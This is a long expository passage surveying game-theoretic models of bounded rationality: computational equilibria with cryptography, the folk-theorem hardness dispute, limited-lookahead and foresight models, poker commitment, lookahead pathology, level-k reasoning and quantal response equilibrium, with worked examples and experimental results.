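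Other models limit the player's running time, usually to polynomial time, instead of charging for it. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) starts from a game in which Ann seals one of two choices in an envelope, Bob names one of the two, and Ann then opens or destroys the envelope. She wins if she opens it and the choices differ. Players without envelopes can use a commitment scheme, in which Ann sends a coded message that fixes her choice and later sends a key that reveals it. Bob could decode the message at once if he had unlimited computing power, but in polynomial time he learns nothing useful from it, so the two possible messages are effectively in the same information set.

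Players who pay for computation may have no best response, because for each codebreaking program there may be another that runs slightly longer and succeeds slightly more often. Halpern, Pass and Seeman therefore let a player in equilibrium ignore gains that shrink towards zero faster than one over any power of the key length. Every Nash or sequential equilibrium of the envelope game then has a counterpart in the coded game.

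In *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025), Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues consider the earlier definitions too complicated for game theorists who don't know cryptography. They also show that an epsilon-equilibrium can fail when a tiny chance of breaking a code carries a huge prize. A 1 in 2^128 chance of winning 2^140 dollars is worth 4,096 dollars on average, though in practice nobody would ever win. In a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, players compare average results over a limited number of plays, and a deviation counts only if it comes out ahead noticeably more often than it falls behind. Lucky codebreaking therefore no longer counts as a profitable deviation. Players would also ignore any other sufficiently rare event, including real disasters, so the concept is less suited to insurance than to cryptography.

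### The dispute over repeated games

The folk theorem appears to avoid the difficulty of computing equilibria. Players in an infinitely repeated game agree on a schedule of moves. If one of them deviates, the others punish that player forever by holding them to the minimax value, the lowest payoff they can force on someone who responds as well as possible. With two players, finding the punishment means solving a zero-sum game, and Littman and Stone used this to find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

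*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) first proves that, with three players, by contrast, working out the punishment is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The proof uses a network of n points, some of them joined by lines. Two punishers each name a point and one of three colours. The third player wins 1 by guessing the point that one of them named, or if their answers conflict, as when they give two joined points the same colour. If the network can be coloured so that no two joined points share a colour, the punishers can follow that colouring and hold the third player to an average of 1/n. If it can't, the third player can always average at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). An accurate calculation of the punishment would therefore settle whether such a colouring exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

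To show that no other kind of equilibrium is easy to find either, Borgs and colleagues add an onlooker, the "kibitzer", to an ordinary game. In each round the kibitzer picks one player and suggests a different action. If the suggestion would have earned that player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player. Everyone can secure at least 0 and the payments cancel out, so in equilibrium everyone gets exactly 0. The kibitzer therefore never has a profitable suggestion, which means the original players are in a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Finding an equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is thus as hard as finding one for a two-player game played once, which is a PPAD-complete problem.

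In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) accept Borgs and colleagues' proof but reject their conclusion. Borgs and colleagues require equilibrium strategies to run in polynomial time but allow deviators unlimited computing power. They also assume that players cannot remember their earlier coin tosses. Halpern, Pass and Seeman limit deviators to polynomial time as well and let players remember their tosses. If secure public-key encryption also exists, a computer can then find an epsilon-equilibrium in polynomial time.

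The equilibrium depends on the punishers randomising together, because the best punishment is hard to compute when they randomise separately but easy to find by linear programming when they share a random plan. The players begin by following a fixed schedule of moves. If someone deviates, the others use their next moves to exchange an encrypted random number, which the deviator cannot decode despite seeing those moves. Each punisher then puts the number into the same formula to generate a shared sequence that looks random, which they use to punish the deviator forever.

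Punishing may hurt the punishers too, which makes the threat doubtful. One version of the strategy therefore makes each punishment temporary, so that it passes a stricter test requiring players to respond well after any history. This version also replaces the encryption keys regularly, because for any published key there is some program with the secret built into it. A player using that program would profit, even though nobody has an efficient way to find it.

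Both results are correct because they use different definitions of equilibrium. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) still cites the hardness of the minimax value as the obstacle to extending Littman and Stone's method beyond two players. The reply shows that this obstacle depends on who may deviate. The reply is less convincing as an account of how people or firms cooperate. They would have to exchange encryption keys through their moves, and one misread move could ruin the exchange, as with Neyman's passwords.

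### Preparing before the game

Chess players do much of their thinking before a game, when they have more time. In *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints* (Orton, 2021), each player has an ordinary program that must move quickly and a stronger one that can run for longer. Before the game, a player chooses positions in which to memorise the stronger program's moves, and each memorised position reduces the player's payoff by a small amount. Payoffs range from 0 to 1, so memorising a position can't raise the expected payoff by more than the probability that the position arises. If the reduction is 0.00001, a position that comes up less than once in 100,000 games isn't worth memorising.

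Preparing against a predictable opponent takes little computation. An opponent who varies their moves forces the other side to memorise many more positions. Orton proves that, against players who can prepare, a strategy with a good guaranteed result must be quite random. Perfect play in chess needs no randomness, because a player who knows the best move can make it every time. But players with limited time may do better by sometimes choosing a move that seems slightly worse.

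Orton tested this with the chess program Stockfish. Both sides took 10 milliseconds per move, and one side could also memorise moves that Stockfish had found in 50 milliseconds. The other side chose at random between its two best moves, picking the weaker one more often as a setting r increased. Memorising moves was very effective when r was small and less so as r increased. Above about r = 100, where the program plays a move that is one pawn worse about 27% of the time, the weaker moves hurt the randomising side more than the unpredictability helped it.

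White gained more from preparation than Black, which moves second and has to memorise more variations to reach the same depth. White also starts with a slight advantage. The experiment measured how well one side could prepare against a fixed opponent that did not prepare in return. It therefore supports the idea of a trade-off between strength and surprise, but does not test Orton's predictions about equilibrium.

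### Growing power and no equilibrium

More computing power does not necessarily bring players closer to an equilibrium. The no-trade theorems hold that rational people who start with the same beliefs won't trade on private information, because an offer to trade reveals that the other side knows something. In *Will AI Trade?* (December 2025), Li and Deng asked whether limits on computation could lead AI agents with identical information to trade. In their "unfolding game", each player commits to an endless sequence of moves that eventually repeats, and the length of the repeating part measures the player's computing power.

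Matching pennies, in which a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, illustrates the model. Suppose the matching player repeats heads-tails and the opponent repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, each move in one pattern meets each move in the other exactly once, as if both players were choosing at random, so each wins half the rounds. The matching player could win two thirds by always playing tails, a gain of one sixth. With longer patterns of slightly different lengths, such gains shrink towards zero.

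If both players' patterns have the same length, the same pairs of moves recur in every repetition. One of the players wins at most half the rounds and could win all of them by switching to another pattern. That player can therefore gain at least one half, however powerful the players become. Li and Deng prove that players whose computing power grows at nearly the same rate can reach equilibrium in every two-player game only if, from some point on, their power is never exactly equal.

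If players may also use less power than they have, matching pennies has no equilibrium at any level of power. One player's pattern is always at least as long as the other's. If that player wins less than two thirds of the rounds, they can switch to a pattern of the opponent's length that answers each move correctly and win every round, a gain of more than one third. If they win two thirds or more, the opponent can gain at least one third by reversing every move.

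Li and Deng interpret the resulting endless changes of strategy as trade. But their players have no goods to exchange and no private information, so the theorem has little bearing on actual markets. The result also requires players to commit to a single sequence. As in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium returns if players can randomise among their sequences at no cost, because the number of essentially different patterns up to any given length is finite. The paper therefore shows more about the importance of randomising than about growing computing power.

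### The cost of choosing a machine

The main objection to these models, which also applies to automata models, is that running a machine lowers a player's payoff but choosing one does not. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they assume players know the complexity of every machine on every input and which machine is best. They think this assumption suits players with enough experience to know how the machines behave. It fits a firm choosing between two familiar chess programs fairly well.

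Charging players for computation fits large games much less well. If players pay only for running time, a machine that stores the perfect move for every chess position and looks it up is fast and unbeatable. A charge for program length rules out this table, but a short program that plays perfectly might exist, and the equilibrium would then include it even if nobody knows how to write it. The same problem arises in the dispute over repeated games, with the program that has a secret key built in.

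Another complaint is that computation costs can explain too much. Any strategy that a machine can carry out becomes the best choice if every alternative costs enough to compute. Halpern and Pass reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be imperfect because changing is a nuisance. This is true, but it supports the theory only if someone measures the costs independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. The proposed experiment with a counter of remaining rounds is one way to begin.

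Counting the computation used to choose a machine against a player's payoff leads to a regress, because deciding how long to spend on the choice is itself a computation. Halpern and Pass suggest starting players with a few machines they understand, one of which is used only for thinking and may produce more machines or better estimates of the existing ones. A player stops when the options seem good enough, which is close to Simon's satisficing. But the player still needs some idea of the value of computation before stopping, and recorded chess games offer evidence of how people judge that value.

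Ben-Sasson and colleagues also assume that players agree on how well each strategy does against each other strategy, though learning through repeated play can replace this knowledge in the games they study. Oesterheld (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drops the assumption that players know the results of all computations in advance. His agents face a long series of decisions, such as bets on the digits of π or games against each other. They never stop testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about which choices earn rewards, and they follow the hypotheses whose predicted rewards they actually receive. He proves a folk theorem describing the strategies such agents can settle into when they play each other. These agents don't need to know the best machine at the start, but they need an endless supply of decisions to learn from, which a player in a single chess game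 doesn't have.

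## Players who look only a few moves ahead

A player can decide in advance how long to think. In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proposed that a chess computer look ahead a fixed number of plies (single moves by either player), score the resulting positions, and work backwards as if the scores were the true values. Economists have since developed theories of equilibrium for players who see only part of a game. Computer scientists have found models of games in which searching deeper makes a player worse.

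### Searching to a fixed depth

The scores come from an evaluation function. A simple one for chess adds up the pieces on each side and gives more weight to the stronger ones. *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (Jehiel, 2003) describes checkers programs, starting with Arthur Samuel's in 1959, that use a weighted sum of several measures, such as the lead in pieces and the number of pieces near the centre. Programmers can set the weights by recording many games and checking how often each measure coincided with a win.

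Let e(p) be the score of position p for the player about to move. The value of p at lookahead depth d is then

V(p, 0) = e(p),

V(p, d) = the largest value of −V(q, d − 1) over all positions q that one legal move can reach.

The player applies the backward induction behind Zermelo's theorem but stops after d plies. Games that finish within those d plies keep their true values, and the player picks the move with the largest value.

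The game between Ann and Bob at the start shows how such a player goes wrong. Left pays Ann 3 or 1. Right pays her 0 if Bob stops, or 5 or 2 if he hands the move back. Suppose Ann looks one ply ahead and scores an unfinished position halfway between the lowest and highest payments still possible. Left scores 2 and Right scores 2.5, so she chooses Right. Bob stops, and she gets 0 instead of the 1 she would get by backward induction.

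If Ann looked two plies ahead, she would see that Bob pays 1 after Left. After Right, she would see him choose between paying 0 and giving her the move in a position she scores at 3.5, so she would expect 0 and open with Left. A better evaluation function would also have prevented her mistake. If she scored each position by its average payment when both players move at random, Left would score 2 and Right 1.75, so she would choose Left after looking just one ply ahead.

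This method assumes that the opponent uses the same evaluation function, with the sign reversed, and searches to the same depth. Jehiel sees no reason why either should be true. In a zero-sum game, the assumption is at least cautious. If the scores are close to the true values, a player who prepares for a strong opponent is assured of nearly the equilibrium result or better against a weak one, though a player who knew the opponent's weaknesses could win more. This justification fails in other games, where the opponent is not necessarily trying to hurt the player.

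### Forecasts that turn out to be right

Jehiel (1995), in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, replaced the assumption about the opponent with a forecast. Two players take turns forever, and each forecasts the next few moves, including their own. Each picks the action with the best average payoff over that horizon, and in equilibrium the forecasts are correct. If the players have finitely many actions, an equilibrium always exists and play eventually cycles. Unlike in the automaton models, the players' memory capacity makes no difference.

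It matters a good deal that players forecast their own moves as well. Jehiel's 2003 review has an example with a single player, who can take 1 and stop, or go on and get nothing yet. A player who goes on chooses between two options:

- 2 now, followed by a loss of either ½ or 1
- nothing now, followed by a choice between gaining 2 and losing 1

The best total is 2, from going on, taking nothing and then gaining 2.

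If the player sees only the payments from the current decision and the next one, an ordinary lookahead player goes on, planning to take the 2 at the next decision. Once there, the player sees the later payments and takes nothing. Jehiel argues that someone who played this game often would notice that they never carried out their plan. In his equilibrium, the player knows they will take nothing at the second decision and treats the unseen third decision as an even chance of 2 and −1, worth ½, so stopping with 1 looks better. In this game, the player with the correct forecast ends up with 1 less than the ordinary lookahead player, who reaches the best total by accident.

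With two players, looking further ahead can also hurt. In one game, Ann and Bob take turns, with Ann choosing U or D and Bob choosing L or R. Each new choice brings a payment that depends on both players' latest choices.

| Latest choices | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| U and L | 1 | 1 |
| U and R | 2 | 2 |
| D and L | 3 | 5 |
| D and R | 1 | 6 |

Bob counts the payment from his own choice and the payment from Ann's reply. If Ann considers only the current payment, she answers L with D and R with U. When Ann is playing D, L gives Bob 5 and then 5 again, while R gives him 6 and then 2. He therefore always plays L, and Ann gets 3 every time.

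If Ann has unlimited foresight, Bob alternates between L and R. After an R, she knows that L comes next whatever she does. Switching to U would earn her 2 and then 1, while staying with D earns 1 and then 3, so she stays with D. Bob can therefore play R every other turn, and Ann's average falls to 2. He cannot play R every time, because Ann would switch to U if she expected another R.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with perfect foresight does at least as well as a short-sighted one when the opponent also has perfect foresight. Jehiel points out that this result does not cover looking a few moves further ahead, or facing an opponent who is also short-sighted.

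Short foresight can change other familiar results. Jehiel (2001), in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, applied the idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Heller, in *Three steps ahead*, found that players who look one step ahead can stably coexist with players who look three steps ahead in a version of that game. *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) models whole economies in which people forecast the main economic variables for N periods and assume those variables stay constant afterwards.

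Correct forecasts are plausible when people face the same situation repeatedly, but much less so in chess, where players often reach positions they have never seen.

### Guessing how far the opponent sees

A strong player who wants to set a trap just beyond the opponent's horizon needs some idea of how far ahead the opponent looks. *Computing Rational Decisions in Extensive Games With Limited Foresight* (Turrini, 2016) models players who form such ideas. Each player sees part of the game tree and scores the positions at the edge of that part by averaging the results of some continuations explored to the end of the game. Players also have beliefs about what the others see, how they score it, what they believe about everyone else, and so on.

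In Turrini's example, Ann moves before Bob and Charles. She believes Charles can see only one of his moves, so she expects him to make it. She also believes that Bob thinks Charles can see only a different move. She therefore predicts Bob's move by assuming that Charles will do what Bob expects, but chooses her own move by assuming that Charles will do what she expects.

The chain of beliefs must end, because players can attribute to others only what they see themselves, and each further step covers a smaller part of the tree. Turrini proves that a solution always exists and that a computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of positions in the tree. If everyone sees the whole game and believes that everyone else does, the solution is the one given by backward induction.

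The same restriction prevents players from accounting for opponents who look further ahead than they do. The model therefore suits a grandmaster facing a beginner better than the reverse. It also does not require players' beliefs about others to be accurate.

In *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022), players don't know their opponent's foresight, meaning how many later stages the opponent can see from each move. They treat it like a hidden card and revise their beliefs about it as they watch the opponent move. Where a player's view ends, Rampal values the position at the midpoint between the lowest and highest payoffs still possible, as Ann did above.

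The centipede game shows the effect of this uncertainty. Two players alternate turns, and on each turn a player either takes the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. The last column gives the score for passing when a player sees nothing beyond their own move.

| Move | Player | Ann gets if the player takes | Bob gets if the player takes | Short-sighted score for passing |
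|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 4 | 1 | 33 |
| 2 | Bob | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | Ann | 16 | 4 | 36 |
| 4 | Bob | 8 | 32 | 16 |

If Bob passes at move 4, Ann gets 64 and he gets 16. By backward induction, Bob takes at move 4, so Ann takes at move 3, so Bob takes at move 2, so Ann takes at move 1, and she gets 4 and Bob gets 1. Short-sighted players pass at moves 1, 2 and 3, where passing scores more than taking, and Bob takes at move 4, where he can see the end of the game.

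Now suppose each player is short-sighted with probability p and otherwise sees the whole game. A far-sighted Ann takes at move 3, because Bob will take at move 4 whichever type he is. A far-sighted Bob at move 2 can take 8, or pass and get 32 if Ann is short-sighted and 4 if she is not. If he thinks she is short-sighted with probability m, passing is better when

4 + 28m > 8,

which means m > 1/7. If more than one player in seven is short-sighted, even far-sighted players therefore pass at moves 1 and 2.

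When short-sighted players are rarer, a far-sighted Ann sometimes passes to look like one of them. She does so just often enough that Bob, after seeing a pass, thinks she is short-sighted with probability 1/7. Counting both types, Ann then passes at move 1 with probability 7p, which is 35% when 5% of players are short-sighted. Rampal (2016), in *Behavioral Economic Theory and Experimental Investigation*, describes far-sighted players as considering such effects on their reputation.

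The result depends on the scoring rule. In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, Rampal (2020) concedes that the rule may look arbitrary. The large payoffs at the end of a centipede game pull the halfway score up. If short-sighted players instead scored a position by the lowest payoff still possible, passing would score 2 for Ann at move 1 and 4 for Bob at move 2. Both would take, and the game would end immediately, as in backward induction. Rampal defends the halfway rule by saying that it works well in other sequential games. His model also accounts for experimental results on turn-based bargaining. Neither point shows that people use this rule to score positions at the limit of their foresight.

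### Limited lookahead with hidden cards

Ordinary lookahead doesn't work when players cannot see everything. In poker, unlike chess, the best move in a position depends on what the player would do in other positions. A player who bets only with good hands reveals them, so the value of a bet depends on how often the player also bets with bad ones.

Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, model an unlimited player, called Ann here, who faces Bob, who looks k plies ahead. Bob has an evaluation function h that scores every position in the game tree. At information set I, he may choose any action in the set

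A*(I) is the set of actions a that, combined with the best plan for Bob's later moves, maximize Σₛ [π(s) / π(I)] × Σₛ′ π(s, a, s′) × h(s′).

The first sum runs over the positions s that Bob might be in, and π(s)/π(I) is the probability that he is in s, given Ann's strategy and the deal of the cards. The second sum runs over the positions s′ that Bob can reach k plies later by choosing a, and π(s, a, s′) is the probability of getting from s to s′. Bob may change his plan when he gets there, because he can then look further ahead.

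Three-card Kuhn poker shows how Ann can influence the set of Bob's best actions. Each player puts in 1, and Ann bets 1 more while Bob holds the queen. Suppose she bets with every king and one jack in three, so that three-quarters of her bets come from a king. If Bob calls, he loses 2 against a king and wins 2 against a jack, for an average loss of 1. He also loses 1 by folding, so both actions are in the set. If Ann bluffs slightly less often, the set contains only folding, and if she bluffs slightly more often, it contains only calling.

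Kroer and Sandholm look for Ann's best strategy when she commits to it first and Bob responds. How hard it is to find depends on what Bob can see, how far ahead he looks and what he does when two actions score the same.

| Bob's information | Bob's lookahead | How Bob breaks ties | Finding Ann's best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the exact position | 1 ply | By a fixed rule, or against Ann | Polynomial time |
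| Sees the exact position | 1 ply | In Ann's favour | NP-hard |
| Sees the exact position | 2 plies or more | Any way | NP-hard |
| Some positions look alike | 1 ply or more | Any way | NP-hard |

In the polynomial case, Bob's scores for his moves don't depend on Ann's strategy, so she can work out his highest-scoring moves in advance and delete the others from the tree. If he breaks ties against her, the remaining game is zero-sum and linear programming can solve it. If he breaks ties by a fixed rule, he is predictable and she only needs a best response. Once Bob looks two plies ahead, his choice depends on what he expects Ann to do next, so she has to find the commitments that lead him to the moves that are best for her.

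Oddly, Ann's problem is harder when her opponent breaks ties in her favour. Kroer and Sandholm prove this with a game built from a list of conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Chance picks a condition. Bob scores all his moves equally, so he names whichever of its three parts is best for Ann. Ann learns only which variable he named and says whether it is true or false. She wins if her answer meets the condition. Her best strategy is the set of answers that meets the most conditions, and finding it is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee her more than about 7/8 of the best result.

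Finding a Nash equilibrium between the two players is easy if the limited player sees the exact position and looks one ply ahead, and PPAD-hard otherwise. Kroer and Sandholm prefer commitment to equilibrium because the limited player would have to reason about the whole game to find an equilibrium.

Kroer and Sandholm measured how much Ann can gain in Kuhn poker and in a larger game with two kings, two jacks and two rounds of betting. The game trees have 55 and 199 positions. Bob's evaluation function scored each position by its average result in an equilibrium, plus random errors of varying size, and he broke ties against Ann. They averaged at least 1,000 runs for each setting.

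In Kuhn poker, when Ann moved first and Bob looked one ply ahead, he lost more than he should have, even if he made no errors. With two plies he got the full value of the game. Equilibrium scores can be misleading because they are based on Ann playing her equilibrium strategy after the search ends, which she doesn't have to do. Her winnings in Kuhn poker rose steadily as Bob's errors grew. In the larger game, a second ply helped Bob considerably when his errors were small and independent, but made little difference when they were large.

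These gains are close to the most that Ann could achieve, since she knows Bob's evaluation function exactly. If she were wrong about it, he might exploit her instead. The method solved most versions of the larger game in under two seconds, but failed to finish Leduc hold'em, which has 1,935 positions, in two hours. Modern poker programs that search to a limited depth instead aim to approximate an equilibrium in the full game.

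### When searching deeper makes play worse

Around 1980 the computer scientists Dana Nau and Don Beal found that, in some models of games, a player who searched deeper chose worse moves. Nau called this pathological, and Judea Pearl analysed it in his 1984 book *Heuristics*. In Jehiel's example, Ann's forecasts were better when she saw further, but she lost because Bob changed his behaviour. Lookahead pathology, by contrast, comes from the calculation itself and can occur even if the opponent's behaviour stays the same.

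Suppose every position is either won or lost for the player to move and offers exactly two moves. The evaluation function misjudges a random 10% of positions at every depth. A program searches one ply and works back from the evaluations there to the current position.

- In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. The program wrongly expects a win if it misjudges either of them, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time.
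- In a won position with one winning move, the program wrongly expects a loss if it misjudges the position after that move and judges the other correctly. This happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time.
- In a won position with two winning moves, it has to misjudge both, which happens 1% of the time.

If won positions are equally common at every depth, they make up about 62% of the total. The overall error rate is then 10% with no search, 11.7% after one ply and 14.1% after two. Each ply multiplies a small error rate by about 1.24 on average, so an extra ply helps only if it reaches positions where the evaluation function's error rate is about a fifth lower.

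Pathology therefore arises only when the evaluation function barely improves with depth and its errors are unrelated from one position to the next. Chess meets neither condition well. Positions near the end of the game are easier to judge, and a deeper search sometimes reaches checkmate, where the evaluation has no error. Neighbouring positions also resemble each other. A player who is a queen ahead usually has many winning moves, and the program would have to misjudge every one of them to expect a loss. Jehiel mentions the traps in the tree and the dependence between positions as possible reasons why pathology may not arise in chess or checkers.

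Jehiel is more cautious about the middle of the game, where a position a few plies later may be no easier to judge than the current one. Programs can also reduce the problem by treating scores as probabilities. If each of two moves has an independent 50% chance of winning, ordinary lookahead values the position at 50%, but the chance that at least one wins is 75%. Multiplying probabilities complicates the search.

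### Depth in the tree and depth of reasoning about the opponent

Level-k models describe how well a player reasons about the other player, which is a separate ability from seeing far into the game. A level-0 player moves at random, and a player at any higher level k best-responds to level k − 1. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

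Level-k players examine the whole game tree. In the centipede game above, level-1 players pass at moves 1, 2 and 3, because they expect a random opponent to pass half the time and the later payoffs are large. A level-2 Ann expects Bob to take at move 4, so she takes at move 3. A level-3 Bob expects that and takes at move 2, and a level-4 Ann takes immediately. Level-1 players make the same moves as Rampal's short-sighted players, so early passing in a centipede game doesn't distinguish between the two theories.

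Mistakes are more informative in games where a player can force a win. The winning move is best against any opponent, so level-1 players and above always find it. Level-0 players choose blindly throughout the game, so they miss it near the end as well as near the beginning. Short-sighted players miss it early but find it late, a pattern Rampal observed in his experiments.

Beliefs about an opponent's level can also change during a game. In *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games*, players choose a level based on their guesses about others and revise those guesses from past play, so they reach backward induction if they repeat the game often enough. *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) extends the cognitive hierarchy to sequential games, where even the most sophisticated players can depart from backward induction.

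A player may be limited in both ways and also make random errors. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied contestants from more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right* and found that a model combining limited foresight with random error explained their mistakes well.

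## Players who choose with error

A player who expects an opponent to make occasional random errors may change moves to profit from them, and the opponent may expect that in turn. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) developed this idea in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make errors but know how often everyone else makes each choice, mistakes included.

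### The logit formula

The usual version borrows the logit formula from statistical models of choice. If action a gives a player an expected payoff of u(a), the player chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b)),

where exp(x) means e^x and the sum runs over all the player's actions. The expected payoffs depend on the other players' probabilities, which follow the same formula, so an equilibrium has to satisfy all the equations at once. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists.

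The number λ measures the player's precision. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely. At λ = 1 an action that pays one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and at λ = 5 it is about 148 times as likely. As λ grows without limit, the errors vanish and the equilibria approach Nash equilibria. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, point out that λ depends on the unit of payoff. A player with λ = 1 when payoffs are in dollars has λ = 0.01 when they are in cents.

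A game from a 1995 experiment by Jack Ochs shows how error changes an equilibrium. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns 9 at (Up, Left), 1 at (Down, Right) and 0 otherwise. Column earns 1 at (Up, Right) and (Down, Left) and 0 otherwise. If Row plays Up with probability p and Column plays Left with probability q, then on average Row earns 9q from Up and 1 − q from Down, and Column earns 1 − p from Left and p from Right.

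In the Nash equilibrium both players must be indifferent between their actions, so p is 50% and q is 10%. The prize of 9 doesn't make Row play Up any more often. It only makes Column avoid Left. With error, the equations become

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10q − 1))),

q = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(2p − 1))).

In the solution at λ = 1, Row plays Up about 89% of the time and Column plays Left about 31% of the time. When Column plays Left that often, Row's expected payoff is 2.81 from Up and only 0.69 from Down, so Row is about eight times as likely to play Up. When Row plays Up that often, Column's expected payoff is higher from Right than from Left, but only by 0.79, so Column still plays Left fairly often.

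| λ | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| No error (Nash equilibrium) | 50% | 10% |

As precision rises, Row's play moves far from 50% and then comes back, so error does more than add scatter around the Nash equilibrium. Both players also earn more at λ = 1 than in Nash equilibrium, with Row earning 2.59 instead of 0.90 and Column 0.65 instead of 0.50.

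Ochs ran the game with prizes of 1, 4 and 9, with 16 people in each version playing 56 to 64 rounds with random partners. Row players chose Up more often when the prize was larger, which Nash equilibrium rules out. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, fitted the logit model to his data and found that it predicts the direction of the effect but overstates its size.

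### Errors in a sequence of moves

Most large games are played move by move. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) models players who err separately at each information set, as if a different agent made each of a player's decisions. When players can see all earlier moves, the equilibrium can be found by backward induction that allows for mistakes. The calculation starts with the last player's choice probabilities, uses them to find the expected payoff of passing the move to that player, and continues back to the first move.

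The centipede game from the last section is a good test, because McKelvey and Palfrey had paid people to play it in 1992. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, apply the sequential method to it with a different choice rule, in which the probability of taking is

take^λ / (take^λ + pass^λ).

Payoffs in this game double with every pass, so under the logit formula players would become far more accurate towards the end. The rule above depends instead on the ratio of the payoffs, which doubling doesn't change. The best fit to this game and a longer version of it is λ = 1.16.

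| Move | Player | Payoff from taking | Expected payoff from passing | Predicted to take | Observed to take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 4 | 16.4 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 | Bob | 8 | 18.5 | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | Ann | 16 | 25.3 | 37% | 64% |
| 4 | Bob | 32 | 16 | 69% | 75% |

At move 4, Bob gives up half his money by passing, yet the model predicts that he passes 31% of the time. That chance makes passing more attractive to Ann at move 3, which makes it more attractive to Bob at move 2, and so on. McKelvey and Palfrey had earlier explained the passing by assuming that some players were altruists, but their 1998 model explains it without that assumption.

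The model does less well on the six-move version. Because only ratios matter, it predicts that people play the last four moves exactly as they play the four-move game. But on those moves people took 21%, 53%, 73% and 85% of the time, more than at the corresponding moves of the four-move game.

### Error as a cost of precision

The logit formula also describes a player who makes no mistakes but has to pay for precision. Suppose choosing at random among n actions is free, and moving away from equal chances has a cost. The player maximises

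Σ_a P(a)u(a) − (1/λ) Σ_a P(a) ln(nP(a)).

The second sum, which comes from information theory, is 0 when all actions are equally likely and ln n when the player always picks the same one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so u(a) − (1/λ) ln P(a) must be the same for every action. Solving for P(a) gives the logit formula, where 1/λ is the payoff deducted per unit of information.

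In the example, at λ = 1, Row does best by playing Up 89% of the time. This earns 2.59 and costs 0.35, which leaves 2.23. Always playing Up earns 2.81 but costs 0.69, which leaves 2.12. Tossing a coin earns 1.75 at no cost.

In *Information Theory*, Wolpert derives the formula from an outside observer's standpoint. An observer who knows a player's average payoff but not the player's strategy should assume the most random strategy consistent with that payoff, because any other guess adds information the observer doesn't have. The mathematics is the same as for a gas whose average energy is known, and Wolpert interprets the randomness term as a penalty for computation.

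This model treats limited computation much more simply than Halpern and Pass's machine games do. In those games, players incur a penalty for randomising, and rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium. Here the penalty is for avoiding randomness, so an equilibrium always exists. But the penalty depends only on the final probabilities, not on how hard they were to find. If two chess positions each offer one winning move and one losing move, the formula gives the same error rate for both, even if one win takes a single ply and the other takes forty. A penalty that rises with the complexity of the position would be closer to what chess players face.

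We can't tell from the formula why people err, either. It also follows if players add a random amount to the value of each action and choose the highest total, provided the random amounts have a particular bell-like distribution. Those amounts could be miscalculations or real preferences that the experimenter has left out.

### Choosing λ after seeing the data

Researchers usually pick the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. Nash equilibrium is the limiting case of the model, so the fitted model can hardly fit the data worse than Nash equilibrium does, and a good fit may mean little. The problem is more serious if researchers may also choose the distribution of the errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the model can then match any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some chance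 of being played.

Suppose a player chooses between two actions with payoffs of 1 and 2. The player always judges the better action correctly, but overrates the worse one by 2 on 90% of occasions and underrates it by 18 on the rest. The errors average zero, but the player picks the worse action 90% of the time.

Goeree and co-workers reply that nobody uses such errors in practice. The standard assumption is that errors for different actions are independent and have the same distribution, so the better action is always at least as likely as the worse one. In Ochs's game, this rules out four-fifths of all possible pairs of probabilities. If Row played Up less than half the time, Left would be better for Column, who would choose it at least half the time. Up would then be much better for Row, who would play it at least half the time, a contradiction. Row must therefore play Up at least 50% of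 the time, and similar reasoning puts Left between 10% and 50%. Using a single λ for both players reduces the remaining pairs to a curve. The prisoner's dilemma is a much weaker test, since the model can explain any rate of cooperation below one half.

An experiment in the 2002 paper shows that the model can fail for every value of λ. Each player had a safe action that paid 200 or 160 and a risky one that paid 370 or 10. If players care only about how much money they make on average, every quantal response equilibrium has Column choosing the risky action at least half the time. In six groups of 10 to 12 people, Column players chose it 35% of the time, and less than half the time in every group. Adding risk aversion to the model corrected the prediction, and the amount needed was close to what the same people had shown in separate choices between lotteries.

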